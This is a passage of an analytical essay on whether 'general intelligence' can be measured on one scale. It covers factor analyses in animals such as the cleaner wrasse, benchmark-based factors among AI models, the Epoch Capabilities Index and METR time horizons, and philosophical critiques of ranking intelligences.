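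Results from primates are also mixed. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave a large set of tasks to cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, because few studies had looked at differences among individuals of one primate species. Aellen and colleagues cite the tamarins as a case in which even skill with numbers loaded positively on the first component. But *A Modular Mind?* (2012) describes a comparison of children and chimpanzees in which a single factor was not enough to explain the differences among the chimpanzees.

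Reports of animal g and human g both often give figures near 40 per cent. The formula shows that the figures are similar partly because the animal studies use far fewer measures. Burkart and colleagues put the human figure at around 40 per cent, and Flaim and Blaisdell at about half, from IQ tests with 11 to 17 measures. When the correlations are unequal, the first component's share is at least what the formula gives for their average, so working backwards from the share gives the highest average correlation that fits. The table treats all the figures as principal components, so for dogs it uses the first eigenvalue that Bognár and colleagues report, 2.14 out of a possible 5, instead of their 30 per cent.

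| Group | Measures | First component | Share with no correlation | Highest average correlation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11–17 | 40–50% | 6–9% | 0.34–0.47 |
| Mice | 5 | 38–43% | 20% | 0.23–0.29 |
| Dogs | 5 | 43% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Pigeons, without reaction time | 4 | 44–45% | 25% | 0.25–0.27 |

Pigeons have the highest share among the animals and one of the weaker sets of correlations.

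Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, avoided this problem by analysing the correlations directly. They collected 555 correlations from studies of many species and found an average of 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.087 to 0.287. They regard this as relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. But Aellen and colleagues note that in the same analysis the correlations were significantly positive in all four mammal species and in five of the seven bird species.

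The main objection to Poirier's average, made by Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023) in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*, is that animal tests are noisy. A dog may fail a test because it heard a door slam, and random errors like this weaken the correlation between tests. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If each test has a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half of the variation in scores is noise, an observed correlation of 0.185 becomes 0.37, which is within the human range in the table. How much this raises the average depends on how reliable the tests were. The pheasants showed little consistency even between tasks meant to measure the same ability, which makes the objection plausible but also means that some of these studies had little stable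 ability to measure.

### The cleaner wrasse

If every properly tested species had g, then g might be an automatic result of having a brain. A species without it would count against that idea. Aellen and colleagues looked for such a species among fish, whose brains are on average about a tenth the size of a mammal's or bird's after adjusting for body size. They chose the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger "client" fish, because it does unusually well in experiments.

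They caught 80 females on the Great Barrier Reef, half from a crowded site and half from a sparsely populated one, and gave each fish four tasks:

- **Reversal learning.** A fish learned that food was behind a yellow triangle and not a green disc. Then the experimenters swapped the two and counted the trials it took to adjust.
- **Detour.** The fish had to swim around a transparent barrier to reach food. The score was how often it bumped its head on the barrier.
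- **Number.** Two plates showed different numbers of black squares, from one to nine, and the food was always behind the plate with more.
- **Object permanence.** This tested whether the fish could keep track of something that had gone out of sight.

The fish did no better than chance on object permanence, so that task could not show differences in ability between them, which left three tasks. Four fish died and seven refused at least one task, which left 69 fish.

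The first component explained 38.5 per cent of the variance, compared with 33.3 per cent if the three tests were uncorrelated, and the number task loaded on it negatively. The correlation was 0.03 between reversal learning and the detour, −0.14 between reversal learning and number, and −0.05 between the detour and number. With 69 fish, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.12 in either direction, so all three correlations are what we would expect if the abilities were unrelated.

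A fifth task, like the detour, was supposed to measure self-control. The fish could eat flakes or prawn from a plate, but the experimenter removed the plate as soon as a fish touched the prawn, which it preferred. Yet fish that did well on this task tended to do worse on the detour (−0.28), and Aellen and colleagues say they can't explain why.

Aellen and colleagues argue that using few tasks makes their negative result stronger, because a false g is easier to get that way. Three unrelated tests have about a one in eight chance of all correlating positively, and with more tests the chance is tiny. They are right about false positives, but the greater risk in a study like theirs is missing a weak g. A rough calculation suggests that they would probably have noticed a g of ordinary strength. The three correlations average −0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.19 to 0.08, which excludes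 Poirier's average of 0.185. The interval doesn't exclude a weaker g, or an ordinary one hidden by unreliable tests. They call the study preliminary and acknowledge that skill with numbers may not belong in a test of g.

Woodley of Menie and colleagues reanalysed the same data and reported a general factor after all. They weighted the tests equally instead of estimating the weights from the data, arguing that equal weights usually carry over better to new samples. They averaged each fish's ranks and correlated every test with that average. All the loadings were positive, and the factor explained 29.9 per cent of the variance. When they added the prawn task, it explained 19.3 per cent.

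These figures support the original conclusion. A test is bound to correlate with an average that includes it. Even if three tests are unrelated, each has a loading of 0.58 on their average, and the factor accounts for 33.3 per cent of the variance. With four unrelated tests, it accounts for 25 per cent. Both reported figures are below the level for unrelated tests, as expected when the correlations are slightly negative on the whole. The three near-zero correlations in the original paper are enough to reproduce the published loadings of 0.54, 0.60 and 0.50.

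Woodley of Menie and colleagues also compared the wrasse with 12 other species and found no significant difference. They compared square roots, so the wrasse's 19.3 per cent became 0.44, against an average of 0.54 for the others. Four unrelated tests would have scored 0.50, even closer to the average, so the comparison could not have detected a species without g. They do advise caution, because their factors account for less variance than a single test does.

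Their other arguments are better. Individual fish differed much less from one another on the number task than on the other tasks, which makes any correlation with it hard to detect. They also cite an experiment by Prentice and others in which 80 Trinidadian guppies did three learning tasks and a general factor accounted for 57 per cent of the variance. So even if cleaner wrasse lack g, it doesn't seem to be simply because they are fish. Data from many more species would be needed to support the proposal by Aellen and colleagues that warm-blooded animals have general-purpose brains and cold-blooded animals have more modular ones.

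Bonin, Manrique and Bshary (2025) tested working memory in wrasse in *Cleaner wrasse failed in early testing stages*. Working memory correlates with g in people and mice, so if wrasse have no g, their working memory might be poor as well. In one experiment, five fish could enter four compartments, each with one piece of food, and had to avoid those they had already emptied. They did no better than chance. In another, 23 fish ate from behind one of two plates and, 5 to 10 seconds later, had to choose the other. They were right in 52.3 per cent of 1,038 trials, which is not significantly better than guessing. In a similar experiment, 15 fish were also right close to 50 per cent of the time. In a fourth, nine fish were slower and made more mistakes when they couldn't see where food remained.

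Bonin and colleagues doubt that the species has working memory, though they accept that failing these tests can't prove it doesn't. In earlier research, wrasse remembered which plate they had visited 2.5 to 15 minutes before, so it is strange that they failed after ten seconds, and the new set-ups may have confused them. The results are also less relevant to g than they seem, because Bonin and colleagues measured how well wrasse perform as a group, whereas g concerns whether the same individuals do well on different tasks. Even if every fish in a species had a terrible working memory, those that were better at counting could also be better at detours.

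### Differences within a species and differences between species

A general factor found in dogs describes how dogs differ from one another, not how they compare with fish or people. This is because the analyst first sets the average score on every test to zero, which removes any information about how well dogs perform as a species. Adding 20 marks to every dog's score on every test would leave the correlations, the loadings and the factor unchanged. The average dog and the average person each score zero on their own species' factor, but the two scores can't be compared.

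The percentages can't be used to rank species by intelligence either. In the table that Woodley of Menie and colleagues compiled, the general factor accounts for 57 per cent of the variance in guppies and 19 per cent in chimpanzees, so ranking by percentage would put guppies well above chimpanzees. A high percentage means that individuals who did well on one task also tended to do well on the others, which could be true even if every individual in the species did badly by human standards.

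Giving every species the same tests would help, but a strong g within each species would still not guarantee a ranking of the species. Here are invented scores for three dogs and three monkeys on two tests.

| Animal | Following a scent | Remembering pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 70 | 20 |
| Dog 2 | 80 | 30 |
| Dog 3 | 90 | 40 |
| Monkey 1 | 20 | 70 |
| Monkey 2 | 30 | 80 |
| Monkey 3 | 40 | 90 |

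Within each species, the two tests correlate perfectly and each animal dominates the one before it, so g could not be clearer. But no dog dominates a monkey, or vice versa, and across all six animals the correlation is about −0.8. An analyst who saw only the dogs would have good reason to put them on a single scale, but couldn't know that the scale would be useless for comparing them with monkeys.

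Researchers can test this in real species. *A Modular Mind?* describes an experiment in which long-tailed macaques and olive baboons did the same set of physical and social tasks. The two species differed on particular kinds of task, and a general factor could not explain the differences. Other pairs of species might differ on every kind of task. Finding out would require comparing species' average scores on shared tests, which can't be done by studying individuals within one species.

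*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* extends the warning to newer methods of scoring tests, which estimate a person's ability and each question's difficulty together. Those estimates are relative to the population the data came from, so they can't properly be compared with estimates from another population, even if both took the same test. A factor extracted from a group of AI models has the same limitation. Using g to show that a machine has reached "dog-level" would require a factor that held across dogs and machines together, and Bognár's study of 129 dogs can't establish one.

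## Putting AI models on one scale

AI models are easier to compare with each other than dogs and monkeys are, because they can all take the same tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand exam questions, and AI companies publish many benchmark results with each model they release. Researchers can use these results to look for a general factor, as psychologists have done with people, and they find a strong one. It is harder to say why this factor exists and whether it gives a scale on which distances are meaningful.

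### A general factor among models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) collected scores for 3,862 language models from a public website and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They used 12 tests of maths, reading, common sense and factual knowledge. The correlations between tests were all positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. They say that in people the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance.

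Much of that difference could come from the tests. Three of the 12 are collections of knowledge questions, and scores on them correlate at 0.98 or more, so they are nearly the same test counted three times. If we keep only one test from each group of near-duplicates, eight tests remain and the average correlation is about 0.65. The models' scores are also less noisy than people's, because models don't get tired and can answer thousands of questions. Their typical reliability was 0.97, compared with perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 for one part of a human IQ test. None of the tests was spatial. In people, the verbal parts of an IQ test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, or 0.69 to 0.80 after the standard correction for noise. So on tests of this kind, models may be no more one-dimensional than people. Ilić and Gignac doubt that test length explains everything, since the six shortest tests still correlated at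 0.63.

They call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence" because the models may only have achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training. They leave that question open. This is Chollet's distinction between having skills and being able to learn new ones, and a correlation between test scores can't show whether the models have both.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found an even stronger factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten popular benchmarks. They see this as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing, so they adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. Across ten models, the combined result correlated with average benchmark scores at 0.86. But one test, in which the model chooses the picture that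 completes a pattern, had almost no correlation with the benchmarks (0.09). That figure is uncertain because only ten models were tested, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7. The strength of the factor may depend on which tests researchers choose, as it did with the pheasants.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks agree on which of two models is better about 77 per cent of the time. That is much better than the 50 per cent expected by chance, but the benchmarks disagree on almost a quarter of pairs.

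### Why the correlations may be inflated

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest figure. Nineteen models had scores on all five of its main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, coding and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in those scores. By the formula used for people and animals, the average correlation between benchmarks is therefore at most 0.88, compared with at most 0.47 in people.

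Krakauer gives several reasons for caution. Companies design each model to beat the last, so models aren't a random sample from a population, and old ones are worse than new ones at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Models also learn from much the same text, which could give them the same strengths and weaknesses even if no single ability produces the scores. And developers know which benchmarks matter. If a company works separately on coding, maths and science before each release, its scores in all three will rise together, even if progress in one doesn't help with the others.

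Krakauer corrected for the first of these problems by estimating how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time, then checking whether each model did better or worse than expected for its release date. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. All the correlations remained positive, with an average of 0.71. So improvement over time explains some of the factor but not most of it. The correction doesn't account for shared training data or developers' efforts to do well on known tests.

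Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately, using four of the benchmarks.

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the factor was strongest when every company was building bigger models of the same kind, and that it weakened as companies began to specialise. But each period contains only three to eight models, and with three models the first component has to account for at least 50 per cent of the variance, whatever the scores are. When he shuffled the scores at random to simulate unrelated benchmarks, the first component still reached 64 per cent about one time in twenty with seven models, and it would do so more often with four. A figure of 64 per cent from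 four models is therefore very weak evidence for the factor. He acknowledges that he can't confirm a second factor in the latest period from these data.

Even a real fall in the correlations between benchmarks might not mean that models had become more specialised. The correlations also shrink when all the models in a period are about equally good, or when nearly all get full marks, because their scores then differ less.

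Krakauer's evidence that models gain some skills at the expense of others is weaker still. After removing the first component, he finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing the component would produce a similar figure even if no skill came at the expense of another. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average from its five standardised scores. The remaining scores then add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. If the remaining scores vary equally across the five benchmarks, the average correlation has to be −0.25. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition maths correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic correlates with coding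 (0.53), so there may be two narrower abilities beneath the general one.

### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests a different second dimension. The analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores from those of similar models. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, less than in the other studies, partly because this share falls as researchers add tests.

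The second component gives positive weights to benchmarks on which a model acts as an agent, by doing office work in a simulated company, operating a computer or building a factory in a video game. It gives negative weights to tests of vision and the hardest maths. A colleague of the analyst saw the list and said "it's Claude", Anthropic's family of models, and the five models with the highest scores were indeed all Claudes. The five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

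This component was only borderline significant when compared with components from random data, but it is still useful for thinking about what the general factor is. Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only make progress by increasing it. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but customers want all of them, so developers work to improve them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths, which is slight evidence for the contingent world.

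Psychologists have a similar disagreement about whether g is one capacity or the sum of many processes. Which side is right doesn't affect how we rank existing models on familiar tasks, but it matters a great deal for a task that no developer has worked on, because only in a deep world would we have good reason to expect the model with the highest general score to do best.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

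Epoch AI has turned the general factor into a single scale for models, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the research paper behind it, though Epoch AI runs the index independently. A single benchmark can compare models only for a short time. It can't show which of two models is better if both score zero or both score 100 per cent, and models improve so quickly that they soon pass through the range in between.

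The formula is:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

- Capability is a single number for each model.
- Difficulty is a single number for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it.
- Slope is how sharply scores on a benchmark rise as capability increases.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI adjusts it for benchmarks on which guessing earns marks.

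To get from a score to a capability, we reverse the formula:

slope × (capability − difficulty) = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

Suppose two models score 88 and 27 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 1. For the first, 0.88 ÷ 0.12 is 7.33, and the natural logarithm of that is 2.0, so its capability is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. For the second, 0.27 ÷ 0.73 is 0.37, and the natural logarithm of that is −1.0, so its capability is 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty. The models are therefore 3 units apart. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

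Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes in advance, so Epoch AI has to estimate them together with the capabilities. This works because some models take several of the same benchmarks. Suppose model X has taken only an easy benchmark and model Y only a hard one, and each scored 50 per cent. We can't tell from these scores alone which is better. A third model, Z, has taken both and scored 88 per cent on the easy one and 27 per cent on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, Z is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are 3 units apart. Y is therefore 3 units more capable than X.

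With real data, the estimates never fit every score exactly, so Epoch AI computes the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit best overall for around 200 models. A new result can slightly change the estimated capability of a model that nobody has retested. Epoch AI acknowledges that describing a model's capabilities with a single number is "over-simplified".

The formula also doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Epoch AI therefore chose two fixed points, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ratios between capability scores have no meaning, as with degrees Celsius.

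Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra topped the index with 166 after its release in September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 162. Epoch AI also calculates an index for each of several fields. Astra set a record of 170 in maths, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Neither model leads in both fields, which looks a lot like the Claudiness described about a year earlier.

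A different choice of benchmarks and weights can therefore change which model ranks first. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a rival index on which Astra scored 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points behind Fable 5.1. The office and the robot builders had the same problem with systems A and C, though Astra and Fable 5.1 are far more alike than those systems were.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places on Epoch's index. Epoch AI gave these two and four other models real tasks from its own work, and none of the six met the standard it sets for employees. A model can lead the others on the index and still not be good enough for a particular job.

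### Does the index have equal intervals?

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear and says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. That would make it an interval scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* rejects this claim and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals.

The distances between models depend on the S-curve, which Epoch AI chose because it is conventional. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent counts as 1 unit, and a rise from 88 to 95 per cent counts as almost 1. If the curve were a straight line, the second rise would count for less than a third of the first. It is hard to tell from the data which curve is better. The essay cites a comparison in which the S-curve explained 86.4 per cent of the variation in scores and a straight line with flat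 ends explained 86.8 per cent. Epoch's method also assumes that the curves for all benchmarks differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

The unit has a real meaning only if every benchmark has the same slope. If that slope is 1, a gain of 1 unit multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.7 on all of them. Chess ratings work similarly: a lead of 100 points gives the same chance of winning whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. But benchmarks have different slopes, and on one with a slope of 2, the same gain multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

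Even with equal slopes, the scale would measure only how well models answer benchmark questions. A model that beats another in 999 out of 1,000 coding contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but that doesn't mean it is 1,000 times better at coding.

### The same progress as a line and as a curve

Another popular measure appears to show a very different pattern of progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Time horizons have risen exponentially, while Epoch's index has risen in a fairly straight line.

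The essay shows that they are close to being the same graph. METR fits its results with this formula, where h is the model's time horizon and t is the time people need for the task:

chance of success = σ(slope × (log h − log t))

This is Epoch's formula with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. If log h (to base 2) rises by 1 each year, the time horizon doubles each year, for example from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8. The same progress is a straight line when plotted as log h and an exponential curve when plotted as h. When the index was launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are four doublings, or a time horizon 16 times as long.

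Reading the exponential curve as the real speed of progress gives strange results, even though time has a true zero and familiar units. In early 2026, METR's figures were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If minutes were amounts of capability, this gain of 426 minutes would be bigger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same gain is 1.3 doublings, which sounds much more reasonable for a new version.

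According to the essay, the curve may be exponential because of how long people take on harder problems, rather than because of how AI improves. As a problem gets harder, the time a person needs grows much faster than the difficulty seems to. Most adults could answer a times-table question in a second but might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem from a graduate maths exam. If the difficulty of the problems that models can solve rises steadily, their progress will look exponential in human hours. The hours also depend on who does the tasks. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its outside testers on tasks taken from METR's code.

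Employers pay for labour by the hour, so there is still a good case for using hours when the question is about work. A model that can do tasks twice as long might reasonably count as twice as useful, but the limited evidence on productivity doesn't fit this well. While time horizons grew from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from a 20 per cent loss of productivity to a 20 per cent gain, with many caveats.

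A model's time horizon can fall when its performance improves. If Opus 4.6's results are edited so that it succeeds at all the short tasks it failed, its time horizon falls by about 25 per cent. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it reaches 50 per cent success at a shorter task length. This is a worse problem than unequal intervals, because it means the time horizon isn't always reliable even as an ordinal scale.

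### What survives without equal intervals

The best defense of the index is that most of its uses don't require equal intervals. Changing the S-curve would stretch some gaps and shrink others, but it would rarely reverse the order of two models with a large gap between them. According to the essay, models' scores on the index correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks, so replacing the scores with ranks would give a very similar graph.

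Many claims about trends also hold when the scale's intervals are unequal. If one company took a year to get from 150 to 160 and another took six months, the second was faster over that stretch, however much improvement those 10 points represent. Forecasting when models will reach the level of a particular benchmark doesn't require equal intervals either, though forecasters have to assume that the trend will continue. Comparing gains on different parts of the scale does require equal intervals, so without them a gently curving graph can't show that progress is accelerating.

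Progress on the index seems to have suddenly become faster in 2024. Smoothly stretching the scale would not remove the jump in speed, because it would multiply the speeds just before and just after the jump by the same amount. A sceptic who attributes the jump to the scale has to show that the scale changed at that point.

In 2024, companies began releasing models that work through a problem at length before answering, and researchers introduced many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. The newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those from before 2024. The essay suggests that if they were better suited to the new models' strengths, the index may have started measuring a slightly different ability just as those models arrived. METR's time horizon shows a similar acceleration at about the point where models move from its very short tasks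 to its longer ones, so the two measures may share a flaw. This explanation fits the data, but the essay acknowledges that it is far from conclusive. The slopes would also be steeper if progress really had become faster and the new benchmarks were better at distinguishing between models.

### Adding people to the index

A scale that includes only models can't show whether any of them is human-level. In September 2026, researchers tried to solve this by treating nine groups of people as extra models. The groups ranged from average people to committees of experts, and their scores came from published studies of the benchmarks.

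Putting people and models on a single scale led to a contradiction. Average people do well on some visual puzzles that many models struggle with. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, skilled people working outside their own field score 22 per cent, less than they would get by guessing, while the best model scored about 95 per cent. Epoch's formula can't produce both results because its slopes are always positive, which means the test-taker with the higher capability should do better on every benchmark. To use one scale, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

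The researchers then rated every model and every group of people on four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four, and a strong ability can compensate for a weak one. A computer derived the abilities from the benchmark scores, and the researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

| Axis | What its benchmarks test | Best models compared with people |
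|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Biology, chemistry, physics and advanced maths | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks such as software projects | About level with skilled non-experts |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and common sense | Unknown, because recent models haven't taken them |

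This model predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did. It also answers "is AI human-level?" more usefully, since the answer differs from row to row. But being above every group on the science axis means less than it seems, because these benchmarks reward knowledge across a whole field. Models have been above the human groups on this axis since 2023, long before anyone would have said they could do a scientist's job.

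Only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and test-takers have about six scores each on average. When the researchers ran the analysis repeatedly without further assumptions, different runs produced different axes. To get the same axes each time, they had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled non-experts on every axis, and that each new version of a model is probably better than the last. Because the analysis assumes this about experts, its results can't be evidence that one group of people matches or beats another on every axis.

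Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those four, the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence, but were about to overtake every group, including committees of experts, on agentic capabilities. Both placements fitted the scores equally well. So even someone who accepts the rest of the method can't currently tell from the data whether AI has passed the average person at solving unfamiliar puzzles.

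The fluid intelligence result may already be out of date, because the researchers finished just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles. EconoTimes (2026) reports that it scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard harness, the software around a model during a test.

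## The argument that intelligence has no single ranking

Researchers who tried to add people to an index built for AI models couldn't place both on a single scale. Many arguments about the future of AI nevertheless assume that such a scale exists. Some philosophers and AI researchers reply that it doesn't, and that better data won't reveal one.

### From mouse to Einstein

The best-known version of the line comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he notes that people usually picture a scale from the "village idiot" to Einstein, which he finds parochial. His own line starts with a mouse, followed by a chimpanzee, then the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, and it continues far to the right. He puts those two close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the "brain-design-distance"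 between them is tiny compared with the distance from the village idiot to a chimpanzee. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had disagreed when he saw the diagram in 2006, telling Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged "way off on the right".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a single scale of intelligence to forecast that AI won't stop at human level. In a talk quoted in CSER's *Nick Bostrom TED talk* (CSER is a Cambridge centre that studies catastrophic risks), he imagines AI taking many years to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. "A few moments later" it passes Ed Witten, a famously brilliant physicist.

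If that is right, seeing AI surpass animals gives people little warning. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates this with invented dates. If AI reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030, it might reach an average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

This argument compares the sizes of gaps, so it needs more than an order. Differences in brain design are a poor measure of those gaps because they have no direction. An octopus's brain differs from ours far more than a chimpanzee's does, but we can't tell from that whether the octopus belongs below the chimpanzee, above it or nowhere on the line. Anatomical similarity also doesn't measure how much work engineers would need to do to get from one point to the next, which is what the forecast is about.

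Other units give conflicting answers. The Slate Star Codex post tries the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score about 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The gap between mouse and chimpanzee is larger by ratio (five times against three), but the gap between chimpanzee and person is larger by subtraction (5 points against 2), and the scores provide no basis for choosing between the two methods.

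The same post also discusses data on how long machines take to cross the human range. The researcher Katja Grace, who collected the data, found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. She suggests that harmful mutations keep people's abilities spread out. Breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or will be easy to improve. So the similarity of human brains may be weak evidence about how fast AI will pass through the human range.

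Another explanation in the post is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their average performance stays in the human range for a long time. Self-driving cars, for example, had quick reflexes and never got lost but coped badly with ice and stray animals. The post still calls it surprising that the average lands in the human range so often.

Chess is a single skill, and a defender of the line could say that a system with general intelligence would move along it faster. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein. He adds that AI covered that distance in less than 7 per cent of its 75-year history, or about five years. That is fast by historical standards, but much longer than a few moments.

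### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the line itself and not only to the spacing of the marks on it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and any finite system can succeed in only some of them.
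3. Nobody has a uniquely correct way to divide them into kinds, or a uniquely correct set of weights for adding the kinds up.
4. Success at one kind is often a poor guide to success at another, so a single total loses a huge amount of information.

They conclude that any single scale of general intelligence is an artificial composite, which somebody could have put together differently with equal justification.

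Almost all our plans would also fail at once in the deep sea, the middle of the sky or interstellar space, and we can't sense electrical fields in water or dodge softballs while hovering. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it would be unfair for a dolphin to judge us by how we do in its surroundings, just as it would be unfair for us to enter a self-driving car in a chess tournament and call it stupid.

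They replace "narrow" and "general" with "familiar" and "strange". An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, in how it behaves or how it works inside. A dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, though even an octopus has to find food and a mate. AI has no such needs and is built completely differently, so they expect it to be the strangest intelligence we have met. They expect it to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within the same field, without ever being humanlike across the board.

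Changes too slight for a person to notice can make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, mislabel a picture. Critics have taken this as proof that such programs never understood what they were labelling. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and others, which found that classifiers respond consistently to features that people can't see. They argue that on a single scale, one mistake as silly as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle would put a system far below human level. They see the mistake as a sign of a blind spot, which people also have, as optical illusions show.

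That is a little unfair to the single scale. Under Epoch AI's formula, for instance, a capable model can miss some easy questions. But the formula can't account for a model that repeatedly fails one easy kind of task while doing well on harder kinds. Still, neither a bizarre failure on one task nor a brilliant score on one test is good evidence of whether a system has general ability.

Parts of this argument are much older than today's AI. The psychologist Howard Gardner argued in 1983 that people have several specific intellectual capacities rather than a single all-purpose one. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, applied a similar idea to AI in a 2017 essay, arguing that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

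The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, describes chatbots as "savant systems", far above us in some ways and far below in others. Their makers would have to dumb them down for them to match an ordinary person on every task. Anyone who expects a machine that thinks just like us to appear before superintelligence could therefore miss superintelligence coming. Someone who believes in a single scale can accept all of this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that every climber who reaches a summit has to pass the three-quarter mark, but climbers can take different paths. They go further and deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit.

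### How well the premises hold up

There are many possible goals and environments, but fewer of them matter to a ranking than the examples suggest. People, dogs and language models would all fail at the centre of a star, so that environment can't affect how they compare. Only environments where one system does better than another make a ranking difficult.

The premise about weights has no force when one system dominates another, and little when one comes close to doing so. Suppose a system leads a rival by 10 marks on every ability except one, where it trails by d marks, and that the marks are comparable. The rival comes out ahead overall only if the exception gets more than this share of the total weight:

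10 ÷ (10 + d)

If d is 10, the exception must have more than half of all the weight, which few people would find reasonable with twenty abilities on the list. If d is 90, anything above a tenth is enough, and many reasonable people might choose that. So the choice of weights matters a great deal for lopsided pairs and hardly at all for others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore go too far in saying that there will always be a rival model, about as plausible, that gives a very different result.

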